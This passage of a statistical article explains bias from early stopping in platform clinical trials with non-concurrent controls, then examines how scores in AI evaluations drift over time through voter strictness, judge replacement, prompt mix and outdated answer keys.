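Berckmoes, Ivanova and Molenberghs (2018), in *Conditional bias reduction can be dangerous*, found a more extreme failure. In their example, the true mean is zero and a trial stops after its first stage if the average is zero or more. One popular conditional estimator picks the true mean that would make the observed average most likely among trials that stopped. If the average is only just above zero, the estimate is far below zero, because a trial with such a low true mean would almost never stop, and if it did, its average would be barely above zero. The estimator's expected absolute error is infinite at every sample size, while that of the ordinary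 average shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

These objections apply to particular corrections, and the conditional bias exists whether or not anyone can correct it well. A more basic difficulty is that the size of the bias depends on the true effect, which nobody knows. In the drug example, the estimate in a stopped trial is too low by 0.092 if the drug has no effect and by 0.355 if the true effect is 0.32. But the trial is about 180 times as likely to stop in the first case as in the second, so the stop is itself evidence that the drug has no effect. A reader who added 0.355 to the estimate would be assuming that a drug with an effect of 0.32 had been stopped, which almost never happens. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that conditioning on when a trial stopped discards the information in the stopping time.

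The marginal view is useful for choosing a stopping rule or judging how it performs over many trials. On this view, the reported estimate often needs little correction. The conditional view is useful for interpreting a single result, mainly as a guide to the direction of the error. An effect reported after stopping for efficacy is probably too large, especially in a small trial, and one reported after stopping for futility is probably too small.

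Statisticians have long argued about whether early stopping distorts meta-analyses, which combine many trials. Schou and Marschner (2011), in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, studied the effect of leaving out the trials that stopped early. In the drug example, if the reviewer includes every trial and weights it by its number of patients per group, the errors cancel, because 150 × (−0.092) + 300 × 0.046 = 0. If the reviewer drops the stopped trials, the combined estimate is too high by 0.046. The errors can therefore cancel only if all the trials are available, including the disappointing ones.

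Calculating the size of the bias also requires knowing the stopping rule, and many trials never state one. Walter and colleagues examined 52 trials that had stopped for futility and found that 30 had not defined a rule in advance.

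## Why does stopping one arm bias the estimate for a later arm?

The decision to stop or continue Arm 1 also determines which patients the estimate for Arm 2 can use. If Arm 1 stops just as Arm 2 joins, Arm 1 no longer links the old controls to period 2, so the period-adjusted estimator uses only the concurrent controls. If Arm 1 continues, the estimator also uses the old controls, with weight r.

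The old controls' results influence this decision, because the interim analysis compares Arm 1 with them. If they happen to do badly, Arm 1 looks better and is less likely to stop for futility. A futility rule therefore makes the Arm 2 analysis more likely to include the old controls when they did badly by chance, which makes Arm 2 look better than it is.

In their 2022 paper on drift, Bofill Roig and colleagues studied only trials without interim analyses, but they warned that such analyses could cause bias and false positives. A period ends when an arm leaves, so early stopping makes the periods depend on the results. Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig confirmed the warning in *Bias-corrected treatment effect estimators for group-sequential platform trials with non-concurrent controls*. They say the problem arises because the weight given to the old controls depends on those controls' own outcomes.

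### An example with no drift

Suppose the drug with no effect from the previous section is Arm 1 of a platform trial. Each open arm recruits 150 patients per period, the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, and conditions stay the same throughout. Arm 1 stops if its average is worse than the control group's at the interim analysis. This is the same as stopping if the one-sided p-value is above 0.5, meaning that a drug with no effect would do at least this well more than half the time.

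As before, Arm 1 continues in half of all trials, and in those trials its average lead over the control group at the interim analysis is 0.092. Half of this lead comes from chance high results in Arm 1, and the other half from chance low results in the control group.

| Average over many trials | Arm 1 continues | Arm 1 stops |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trials | 50% | 50% |
| Error in the old controls' average | −0.046 | +0.046 |
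| Error in Arm 1's period 1 average | +0.046 | −0.046 |
| Weight of the old controls | 1/4 | 0 |
| Error in Arm 2's estimated effect | +0.023 | 0 |

When Arm 1 continues, chance errors in its average and in the old controls' average both raise Arm 2's estimated effect. The old controls' average is 0.046 too low. Arm 1's average is 0.046 too high in period 1 but not among its new patients in period 2, so Arm 1 seems to get worse by 0.046 between the periods. The estimator treats this apparent decline as drift and lowers the old controls' average by another 0.046, making it 0.092 too low. Because this average has a weight of 1/4, the error lowers the estimated control response by 0.023 and raises Arm 2's estimated effect by the same amount.

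If Arm 1 stops, the old controls probably did unusually well by chance, and including them would have made Arm 2 look worse. But the analysis no longer uses them, so no opposite error offsets the one that occurs when Arm 1 continues. The conditional bias given that Arm 1 continued is 0.023, and the marginal bias over all trials is half that, 0.0115.

A bias of 0.023 is about a fifth of the estimate's standard error, which is 0.108. Simple pooling would produce the same bias if outcomes drifted by 0.046 standard deviations between the periods. If Arm 2 also has no effect, a standard test meant to have a 2.5% false positive rate has a rate of 3.7% in the trials where Arm 1 continues and 3.1% over all trials.

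In trials where Arm 1 continues, the errors tend to favour Arm 2, but the estimates are no less accurate than they would be without the interim analysis. In this example, the root mean squared error is still 0.108, compared with 0.115 for concurrent controls alone. The estimates vary slightly less because Arm 1's interim lead can only be positive, and this exactly offsets the error added by the bias.

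The marginal bias appears only when the analysis uses the old controls after one interim outcome and drops them after the other. If there were no drift, researchers could instead pool all the control patients whether or not Arm 1 stopped. Arm 2's estimate would then be 0.023 too high on average when Arm 1 continued and 0.023 too low when it stopped, so the marginal bias would be zero. The conditional bias when Arm 1 continues would be the same as for the period-adjusted estimator, because it comes from knowing how the old controls compared with Arm 1.

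The bias remains even if the interim decision does not use the old controls. Suppose the researchers compare Arm 1 with a fixed target that happens to equal its true average, and stop the arm if it falls short. Arm 1 still continues only after a lucky start, so its results seem to decline in period 2, and the estimator counts this as drift. The conditional bias is 0.016, smaller than before.

### Deriving the bias

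The general formula applies to the case that Krotka and colleagues study, a trial with two experimental arms and an outcome measured on a continuous scale. Write ȳ₀₁ for the average outcome of the control group in period 1, ȳ₁₂ for the average of Arm 1 in period 2, and so on, with the arm first and the period second. The true effects of the two treatments are θ₁ and θ₂. Arm 1's lead over the control group is

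- D₁ = ȳ₁₁ − ȳ₀₁ in period 1
- D₂ = ȳ₁₂ − ȳ₀₂ in period 2.

The interim decision depends on D₁. If Arm 1 continues, the period-adjusted estimate for Arm 2 can be rearranged, as Bofill Roig and colleagues show, into

estimate = (ȳ₂₂ − ȳ₀₂) + r(D₁ − D₂).

The first part of the estimator is the ordinary comparison of Arm 2 with its concurrent controls, and the second part corrects for luck among those controls. If Arm 1 led the controls by more in period 1 than in period 2, the period 2 controls may have done well by chance. The estimator therefore raises Arm 2's effect by a fraction r of the difference between Arm 1's two leads.

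In a trial without an interim analysis, D₁ and D₂ both average θ₁, so the correction averages zero and only makes the estimate more precise. With an interim analysis, the correction is available only if D₁ fell in the range that let Arm 1 continue. Let C be 1 if Arm 1 continues and 0 if it stops. Both cases then fit in one line:

estimate = (ȳ₂₂ − ȳ₀₂) + C × r(D₁ − D₂).

To find the marginal bias, take the average of each part over all repetitions of the trial, written E.

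1. The comparison with concurrent controls averages θ₂, because all of those patients joined after the decision.
2. D₂ also comes only from patients who joined after the decision. Its average is θ₁ whatever happened in period 1, so C × D₂ averages θ₁ × P(continue).
3. The correction therefore averages r × [E(C × D₁) − θ₁ × P(continue)].
4. Since D₁ averages θ₁ over all repetitions, the expression in square brackets is the covariance of D₁ and C.

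The result is

marginal bias = r × Cov(D₁, C).

The covariance is positive if Arm 1 tends to continue when its interim lead is large, and negative if it tends to continue when its lead is small. It equals the probability that Arm 1 continues multiplied by the average luck in D₁ when it does. In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.092 = 0.046, and multiplying by 1/4 gives 0.0115.

If Arm 1 stops for a reason unrelated to its results, such as the manufacturer running out of the drug, the covariance is zero and Arm 2's estimate is unbiased. The same holds if researchers look at the interim data but would continue Arm 1 whatever they saw, because looking early causes bias only if it can change what happens to Arm 1.

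To calculate the covariance, we assume that D₁ is normally distributed. Most of the symbols are the same as in the previous section. The standard error of D₁ is s = σ√(1/n₁₁ + 1/n₀₁), and Arm 1's true effect in standard errors is δ = θ₁/s. The height of the standard normal curve at x is φ(x), and the area under the curve to the left of x is Φ(x). Arm 1 continues if its z-statistic D₁/s lies between the futility bound c_F and the efficacy bound c_E.

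Arm 1's luck, measured in standard errors, is its z-statistic minus δ. Arm 1 therefore continues when its luck lies between c_F − δ and c_E − δ. A standard normal variable restricted to the range from a to b has the average [φ(a) − φ(b)] / [Φ(b) − Φ(a)], and the denominator is the probability of falling in that range. Multiplying the average by s turns it back into units of the outcome, and multiplying by r gives the effect on Arm 2's estimate. This leads to

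marginal bias = r × s × [φ(c_F − δ) − φ(c_E − δ)]

conditional bias = marginal bias / [Φ(c_E − δ) − Φ(c_F − δ)].

In the example, r is 1/4, s is 0.1155, and both c_F and δ are 0. There is no upper bound, so the second φ term is zero. The marginal bias is 1/4 × 0.1155 × 0.3989 = 0.0115, and dividing by the 50% chance of continuing gives 0.0230.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo's formula for a stopped arm's own bias also contains a covariance between results and the amount of data, but with a minus sign, so futility stopping makes Arm 1's estimate too low on average and Arm 2's too high. In trials where Arm 1 continues, both estimates are too high, by 0.046 for Arm 1 and 0.023 for Arm 2, because both include the same chance error from period 1, with a weight of 1/2 in Arm 1's estimate and 1/4 in Arm 2's.

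The formula contains neither Arm 2's true effect nor the drift, so the bias, in units of the outcome, is the same whether the drug in Arm 2 is very effective or useless. Drift that is equal in all arms cancels out because D₁ and D₂ are each differences between patients from the same period. The period-adjusted estimator can therefore remove drift completely and still be biased.

### Efficacy stopping and the effect of Arm 1

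Stopping for efficacy reverses the sign of the bias. Arm 1 stops when it is far ahead, which is more likely if the old controls did worse than expected by chance. In trials where Arm 1 continues, the old controls therefore did better than expected on average, and including them makes Arm 2 look worse than it is.

This bias is negligible if Arm 1 has no effect, because such an arm rarely looks good enough to stop. With an upper bound of 2.58 and no futility rule, the bias is −0.0004. If Arm 1's true effect is 0.30 standard deviations, about half of all trials stop for efficacy, and the bias in the trials that continue is −0.023. The false positive rate for Arm 2 in those trials falls to about 1.3%. The chance of detecting a true effect of 0.32 in Arm 2 falls from 84% to about 79%, which is no better than using concurrent controls alone.

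Many trials have both rules. The table uses bounds of 0 and 2.58, with 150 patients per arm and period.

| True effect of Arm 1 | Chance that Arm 1 continues | Bias for Arm 2 if Arm 1 continues | Marginal bias for Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 19% | +0.041 | +0.008 |
| 0 | 50% | +0.022 | +0.011 |
| 0.15 | 80% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.30 | 49% | −0.023 | −0.011 |
| 0.40 | 19% | −0.041 | −0.008 |

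Whether Arm 2's estimate is too high or too low on average depends on which bound Arm 1's true effect is closer to. The midpoint between the bounds is 1.29 standard errors, or 0.149 standard deviations of the outcome. If Arm 1's effect is below the midpoint, futility stopping removes more trials than efficacy stopping, and Arm 2's estimate is too high on average; above the midpoint, it is too low. At the midpoint, the chance errors in the trials removed by the two rules cancel out, so both the conditional and the marginal bias are zero.

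With only a futility rule, the bias after continuation is upward, whatever Arm 1's true effect is. When the trial has both rules, even the direction of the bias depends on that effect. The interim result is an unreliable estimate of the effect because it contains the same chance error that causes the bias.

### The chance of continuing

The marginal bias under a single rule is largest when Arm 1 has a 50% chance of continuing. It is small when Arm 1 almost always stops, because the analysis then rarely uses the old controls, and when Arm 1 almost always continues, because the decision removes very few trials and the luck in the remaining ones nearly averages out. Since φ is at most 0.399, the marginal bias cannot exceed 0.399 × r × s in either direction, however the researchers set the bounds.

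The conditional bias has no such limit and grows as continuation becomes rarer. Suppose Arm 1 has no effect and the researchers let it continue only if the one-sided p-value at the interim analysis is below 0.1. It then continues in 10% of trials, after an unusually lucky start. In those trials, Arm 2's estimate is too high by 0.051, almost half a standard error, and its false positive rate is about 6%. The marginal bias is only 0.005, less than half its value under the more lenient rule. The strict rule makes Arm 2's estimate much less trustworthy in the trials where Arm 1 continues, but a designer who looked only at the marginal bias might conclude that the rule was safer for Arm 2.

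### Sample sizes

More data in period 1 increases the bias by giving the old controls more weight, but also reduces it by making the interim result less subject to chance. The next table shows the net result when Arm 1 has no effect, only the futility rule applies, and period 2 has 150 patients per arm.

| Patients per arm in period 1 | Weight r | Standard error s | Bias if Arm 1 continues | Marginal bias |
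|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 150 | 0.250 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| 600 | 0.400 | 0.058 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 1,500 | 0.455 | 0.037 | 0.013 | 0.007 |

The bias is largest when the two periods are equal in size. With equal numbers in Arm 1 and control, r × s is proportional to √n₀₁/(n₀₁ + n₀₂), which is largest when n₀₁ = n₀₂. A trial with four times as many patients in period 1 as in period 2 still has about 80% of the maximum bias.

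Making Arm 1 larger relative to the control group increases the bias. With 300 patients per period in Arm 1 and 150 on control, r rises to 1/3 and the conditional bias to 0.027, because the drift can be estimated more precisely from a larger Arm 1, which gives the old controls more weight. Recruiting more concurrent controls reduces the bias. Doubling them to 300, with every other group at 150, lowers r to 1/7 and the conditional bias to 0.013.

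Making every group four times as large halves both the bias and the standard error of Arm 2's estimate. When Arm 1 has no effect, the bias therefore stays at a fifth of a standard error and the false positive rate stays at 3.7%, whatever the trial's size. Under simple pooling, however, drift does more damage as the trial grows.

### When Arm 1's effect also changes

The derivation assumes that Arm 1 and the control group drift equally. If they don't, the difference between their drifts, multiplied by r, adds to the bias from stopping. In the example with a futility rule, suppose Arm 1's results worsen by 0.10 standard deviations between the periods while the control group's stay the same. This adds 0.025 to the bias given continuation, roughly doubling it to 0.048.

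Unequal drift can bias the estimate far more than this. *Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends* includes a simulated trial, without interim analyses, in which Arm 1's effect rises from 1 to 4 standard deviations between the first two periods. With old controls included, the regression estimated Arm 2's effect as 1.61 on average, when the true value was 2. This rise in Arm 1's effect is much larger than would occur in most trials.

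The two causes are difficult to tell apart in a single trial. When an arm continues under a futility rule, its lead usually shrinks in period 2 because the early lead was partly luck. A drug that is losing its effect would produce the same pattern. Researchers who test for unequal drift after an interim analysis may therefore find signs of it in a trial that has none.

### Later interim analyses, longer trials and more arms

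The covariance formula assumes that the patients in period 2 are independent of those in period 1, that drift is equal in all arms, and that the weight r depends on sample sizes fixed in advance. It doesn't require a normal distribution, but the closed form also assumes that D₁ is normal and that researchers know σ. With 150 patients per group, neither of these two extra assumptions matters much, because averages of that many outcomes are usually close to normal and the data give a good estimate of σ. They could matter more with 15 patients per group. For yes-or-no outcomes, the formula is at best an approximation, because logistic regression estimates are not simple weighted sums of averages.

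The timing of the interim analysis matters more. If the analysis happens when Arm 2 joins, the old controls get weight r if Arm 1 continues and zero if it stops, which is the largest possible change. If the analysis happens later, Arm 1 already has some patients in period 2, so the old controls keep part of their weight even if Arm 1 stops.

Suppose the interim analysis is halfway through period 2, when Arm 1 and the control group have 225 patients each. Arm 1 still has no effect and stops if it is behind. Arm 2 and the control group each recruit 150 patients in period 2 either way. The weight of the old controls is 0.25 if Arm 1 continues and 0.18 if it stops. The marginal bias for Arm 2 falls to 0.004, a third of its earlier value.

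The conditional bias, however, rises from 0.023 to 0.028. Half of the concurrent controls were now part of the interim comparison, so when Arm 1 continues, they too were probably unlucky. Even an analysis of concurrent controls alone would overestimate Arm 2's effect by 0.019 when Arm 1 continues and underestimate it by the same amount when Arm 1 stops, so its marginal bias would still be zero. The marginal bias is largest when the interim analysis takes place as Arm 2 joins, but the conditional bias is not. With that timing, a comparison with concurrent controls alone has neither bias, because none of them had joined when the researchers made the decision.

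The example also has Arm 1 and Arm 2 finishing together, which maximizes their overlap. In many platform trials, Arm 1 would finish first and Arm 2 would continue alone with the control group for a third period. If that period adds 150 patients to each of the two groups, the weight of the old controls' results falls from 0.25 to 0.13, and the bias given continuation falls to 0.012, or about 16% of the now smaller standard error. Bofill Roig and colleagues found a similar dilution in simulations of three-period trials with unequal drift, where less overlap led to fewer excess false positives but a smaller gain in power. Without any overlap, the interim decision cannot affect Arm 2's estimate through the old controls.

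Researchers do not always follow a futility rule. A committee might let a trailing arm continue because other outcomes look promising or because doctors need a clearer answer. C in the formula stands for what actually happens, so occasional exceptions weaken the link between Arm 1's luck and whether it continues, which makes the bias smaller. They also make the bias harder to calculate, because nobody can write down the probability of an exception at each possible interim result.

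An interim analysis of Arm 2 itself would add the kind of bias described in the previous section to the bias that comes from Arm 1. With more arms, the estimate can depend on more stopping decisions. The estimate for a fourth treatment can use controls from before it joined, with three earlier arms as possible links between the periods. If each of those arms could have stopped or continued at one interim analysis, there are eight possible histories, and the old controls can have a different weight in each. The estimate is still biased whenever those weights depend on the same chance variation that affects the old data. But a short formula for the bias may no longer exist, and researchers may have to simulate the whole trial to find its size.

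## How far do measurements in a shared AI evaluation pool drift?

Early stopping causes bias even without drift, but researchers adjust old control data only because of drift, and the adjustment works only if every arm drifts equally. The corresponding questions for AI evaluations are how much an unchanged model's scores change over time and whether the change is the same for every model.

### What can change around a frozen model

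A frozen baseline model can score differently this year than last year for several reasons. Human judges may become stricter, or users may ask different questions. An operator may replace an automated judge (a language model that scores other models' answers) with a newer version, or change the software that runs the tests. In a clinical trial, the equivalent changes would be in the assessors, the patients or the measuring instruments.

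A separate problem arises when a model changes but keeps its name, as if a manufacturer altered the placebo halfway through a trial. Adjusting for drift shared by all arms would not remove this problem. On 2 March 2026, Arena gave an older version of the image model grok-imagine-image a dated name and reassigned the undated name to the latest version, so scores under the undated name from before and after that day belong to different models. Even a fixed version can behave differently if another company hosts it. In August 2026, Arena switched its scores for two image models from an outside host's version to the maker's own service.

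### Votes on unchanged models

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured how human verdicts on frozen models changed. They used 1,260,967 blind votes from Chatbot Arena, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of models. They left out 23 names that could refer to a changing model.

A vote that both answers are bad is an absolute judgement against some standard of what is acceptable, while a vote for one answer only compares the two, so a poor answer can still win. To separate drift from changes in which models were on the site, Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same pair at different times. The changes in voting are in percentage points per month.

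| Verdict on the same pair | Average share | Change, whole period | Change, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model wins, among votes with a winner | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Fourteen pairs of models had enough votes to compare directly across two periods, with at least 50 between May and October 2023 and at least 50 between February and August 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often in the second period for all 14 pairs, and the average share of votes rejecting both rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

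The headline figure of 1.71 points a month mostly reflects 2024, when voters cast 92% of the votes. In the month-by-month estimates, the share is 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, an average rise of about 1.2 points a month. The rise is similar, at 1.1 points a month, for pairs that stayed on the site for at least six months. All three rates are large given that the average share on the benchmark is 17%.

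Comparative verdicts were much steadier, though not throughout. The stronger model's share of decisive votes (votes for one of the two answers) fell by as much as 9.4 percentage points during 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of early models. From December 2023 it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 percentage points below its starting level. It showed no trend in 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points over 7.4 months. A change of 1.9 percentage points would correspond to about 15 rating points, so the study rules out a large average drift in 2024 but not one bigger than the 7-rating-point gap between first and second place in November 2026.

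### Did the voters change, or something else?

Chen and colleagues looked for explanations other than a change in the voters for the rise in "both are bad" votes. They repeated the analysis on subsets of the votes and with various statistical controls. The trend was positive in all 28 versions, at 0.97 to 2.61 points a month, and statistically significant in all but one.

The trend might exist because users started asking harder questions, but controlling for language, difficulty, coding, mathematics, number of turns and prompt length lowered it only to 1.57. On easy English prompts with a single turn, it was 1.30. The log contains no prompt text, so the researchers could not compare votes on identical questions. They estimated how strongly unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter to explain the trend away. The recorded features explain about 2% of the variation in votes on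 the same pair. If complete information about prompts would explain 2.6%, the unrecorded features would have to be 36 times as strongly related to the trend as the recorded ones. If it would explain 10%, they would have to be 2.7 times as strongly related, which is still a lot but more plausible.

Companies might have served the same model with different settings, such as a new system prompt or a lower limit on answer length, but the trend was still 1.16 among models whose answers kept a stable length. Changes to the website don't explain the trend either. The code for the voting page changed 56 times, and the trend was still 1.03 when the researchers compared only votes cast between one change and the next. The jumps at the eleven largest changes averaged 1.6 points in size, the same as at dates without a major change.

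The trend also appears when each voter is compared with themselves. Among 24,508 voter identifiers seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. In 11,642 votes where the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30 points a month. Newcomers also became stricter, as the share of first recorded votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.25 points a month.

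Stricter judging is therefore the most likely main cause. People who have used better AI may expect more, or they may have learned to notice mistakes they used to miss, and the votes can't be used to tell which. Voters were no harsher in the contest right after they saw a strong model, so any such change is probably gradual.

Measurements could still jump when a new leading model arrives, just as a promising new drug raises everyone's expectations in the depression trial. The share of "both are bad" votes on frozen pairs rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, but fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo arrived a month earlier. Chen and colleagues found no consistent pattern across five such arrivals.

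The voters are people who chose to visit a site for comparing AI models, and their identifiers are based on network addresses, which several people may share. The data also end in August 2024. *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, by Arena's Peter Gostev (2026), gives newer figures for contests between the top 25 models. The share of "both are bad" votes fell from 17–20% before reasoning models to about 12% after OpenAI's o1, and then to about 9%. These were the best models of each period rather than a fixed set, so the fall does not show that voters became more lenient. Models may have improved faster than standards rose. In the earlier data, better models and rising standards had roughly cancelled out. A typical model from August 2024 was expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

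### Do all models drift together?

The period-adjusted estimator measures drift on Arm 1 and applies the result to the control group. Chen and colleagues used a closely similar method on eighteen frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how the share of "both are bad" votes changed from month to month, using only pairs without that model. They then subtracted these changes from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.

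Before the correction, seventeen of the eighteen models had a significant upward trend in their share of "both are bad" votes, and the average trend was +1.40 points a month. The correction cut the average to +0.19. If an operator compared a new model's share with a baseline's share from six months earlier, drift at these average rates would make the new model look 8.4 points worse without the correction and 1.1 points worse with it.

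Equal drift is therefore a good but inexact approximation for this outcome. After the correction, three of the eighteen models still had a significant upward trend and one had a significant downward trend. Testing eighteen models at the 5% level would produce about one significant trend by chance.

The correction also drew on hundreds of other pairs, which a small trial lacks, so the peculiarities of individual models could average out, much as they did in the simulated trial with ten treatments. An operator with only one old model linking two periods would depend on that model drifting like the baseline.

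Whether two groups drift equally also depends on the scale, as it does for yes-or-no outcomes in trials. Pairs of open-weight models drifted by 2.12 points a month, and pairs of OpenAI or Anthropic snapshots by 1.41. The open-weight pairs also had a higher average share of "both are bad" votes (23.2% against 13.0%), and the odds of such a vote rose by roughly 13% a month in both groups, which seems to favour measuring drift in odds. But when Chen and colleagues sorted the pairs by strength, the weakest, middle and strongest thirds drifted by nearly the same number of points (1.63, 1.76 and 1.75), or about 11%, 14% and 15% in odds. Neither comparison is clean, because the groups cover different periods, so an operator would have little basis for choosing one scale over the other.

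### Changes in the prompts and the website

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Arena covering 243 models, argues that as prompts shift and models are retired, old contests stop representing how models perform today. Chen and colleagues cite this argument.

The mix of languages can shift. English accounted for 57% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, followed by Chinese at 11% and Russian at 9%. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of prompts were in English and the rest were in over 100 languages, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Such shifts probably have little effect on absolute verdicts such as "both are bad". That verdict made up 15.4% of votes on Spanish prompts and 19.0% on Russian ones, so if a tenth of all votes switched from Spanish to Russian, its overall share would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points.

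The mix of tasks can change a ranking more easily. Suppose model A wins 60% of its coding contests against model B and 45% of the others. If coding makes up 20% of prompts, A wins 48% overall and ranks below B. If coding grows to 40%, A wins 51% and ranks above B, even though neither the models nor the voters' preferences have changed. After LMArena launched a new interface in May 2025, it found that coding and hard prompts had increased substantially, to 26% and 37% of all prompts.

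A change in the software that sorts the prompts can also cause an apparent shift. In the same data, the share of prompts in the "instruction following" category dropped sharply, largely because LMArena had switched to a different language model for labelling them. In LMArena's test, the old labeller found 89% of the prompts that belonged in the category, but only 57% of the prompts it put there belonged. The new labeller found 70% of the prompts that belonged, and 89% of the prompts it put there belonged. Given the same prompts, the new labeller would therefore put about half as many in the category.

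The new interface let users continue a conversation after voting, with a new pair of models that received an earlier answer as context. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Part of the reason seems to be that the Gemini models did better when the earlier answers came from other Gemini models. A correction that assumes all models drift equally would fail here, because some scores rose while others fell.

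Arena made a similar change in 2026. It had been turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models, and on 12 May it began counting these votes. The chats they came from had longer and harder prompts and involved more coding. Arena found that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same maker had written the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term for each effect to its Bradley-Terry model. Arena also planned to add the votes from March to May retroactively, which could change the scores of models active in those months.

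There is less evidence about the test software used to run models on fixed tasks. Arena's *HarnessTax* study tested 21 combinations of models and coding tools. The choice of tool could change the cost considerably even where success rates were similar. Switching software may therefore shift one measure, such as cost, while barely changing another, such as success rate.

### Replacing an automated judge

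An automated judge can change suddenly when an operator installs a new version. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. They expressed each shift in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

| Replacement | Shift in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% |
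| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, not significant | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 0.73 SD stricter | not reported |

These shifts are big, given that a drift of 0.15 standard deviations more than quadrupled the false positive rate in the trial example with pooled controls. If half of a baseline's scores came from GPT-5.4, and the other half and all of a new model's scores came from GPT-5.5, the new model would look worse by about 0.37 standard deviations.

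Some newer judges were stricter and others more lenient, so the direction of the drift is not predictable. Sometimes a bigger problem than a shift in the average is that the scores barely vary. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made it nearly useless for ranking them, though it wrote a different justification for each one.

Rankings also changed. Some of the turnover in the top 30% was noise, because a judge that scores the same proposals twice does not pick exactly the same ones. Beyond that noise, changing versions added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Gemma poses the biggest problem for correcting scores by subtracting a common shift, because its new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. The average shift was small because these two large shifts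 partly cancelled.

Zhang and Yang studied research proposals, not answers from competing AI models. A model's benchmark score averages over many answers, which would smooth out some of the turnover. Averaging would not smooth out a shift whose size depends on quality, like Gemma's, because the scores of a strong model and a weak one would then drift apart.

Other replacements make less difference. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared automated judges on fixed pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Moving from the 1.7-billion to the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 raised agreement with the human choices from 46% to 62% on one dataset. Between successive releases of MiniMax M2, agreement changed by at most 2.2 percentage points on any of the pairwise datasets, and no change was significant. But two judges that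 agree with people equally often can make different mistakes, so they may still produce different rankings.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, looked at companies that use an automated judge to monitor their own product. If scores fall, either the product got worse or the judge changed. Li had the judge repeatedly re-score a fixed set of human-labeled examples, whose scores cannot be affected by changes in the product. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge moved scores by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the results were similar on two datasets.

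A new judge may also favour particular models. *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026) reports that language models acting as judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. If an operator replaced one company's judge with another's, the first company's models could lose an advantage and the second's could gain one. This unequal drift would bias the period-adjusted estimator.

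Keeping the same judge does not fully solve the problem. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose its agreement with human evaluators when the cases it scores change. For instance, a judge validated on short chat answers in 2024 might do poorly on long agent transcripts in 2026.

Operators sometimes change the judge and the definition of the score together. On 12 October 2026, Arena switched from fixed rules to a language-model judge for detecting failed commands in its agent ranking. It also began measuring how often failures occurred instead of how quickly a model recovered from them. Many models' scores shifted. Arena said it would publish older scores recalculated under the new method, which removes the break between periods but is something trial researchers can rarely do.

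### Human baselines and old answer keys

Some benchmarks compare AI models with people. Their makers usually measure this human baseline once and then reuse it. No published study seems to have measured the same baseline again years later, so nobody knows how much it drifts. A repeat would often be hard to interpret, because reports often omit the test conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports of 101 benchmarks for vision models. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, but only one of the 49 stated a time limit for the participants and only one stated the screen resolution. If people scored higher in a second round, it could simply be because they had more time.

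In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds also included the same human-written idea, which participants did not know would return. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a 0-to-10 scale (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01).

Between the rounds, the team had used the first ratings to improve how its system selected ideas. The AI ideas in the second round seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers subtracted the change in the rating of the repeated idea. That change was not statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence that experts as a group become more lenient, though it is better evidence that a small gain between two rounds may have nothing to do with the AI. The change was also in the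 opposite direction from the one on Chatbot Arena, so human judges may not always become stricter.

Answer keys can also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined benchmark questions whose correct answers change over time, such as who holds an office, and found that 24% to 64% of the answers in the key, depending on the benchmark, were out of date by July 2025. Newer models tended to be penalised more, because they more often gave the current answer, which the old key marks as wrong. Rerunning the old baseline would not reveal this problem, because both models are scored with the same key. The comparison would still favour the older model, whose knowledge matches that key.

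### Absolute or comparative?

Absolute scores that depend on judgement drift most. On Chatbot Arena in 2024, the share of answers that voters rejected outright rose by about 14 percentage points on unchanged pairs of models, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat. A single update to an automated judge can move an absolute score by half a standard deviation or more. If the tasks, answer key and software are fixed and a program checks the answers, a frozen model's score should vary only by chance.

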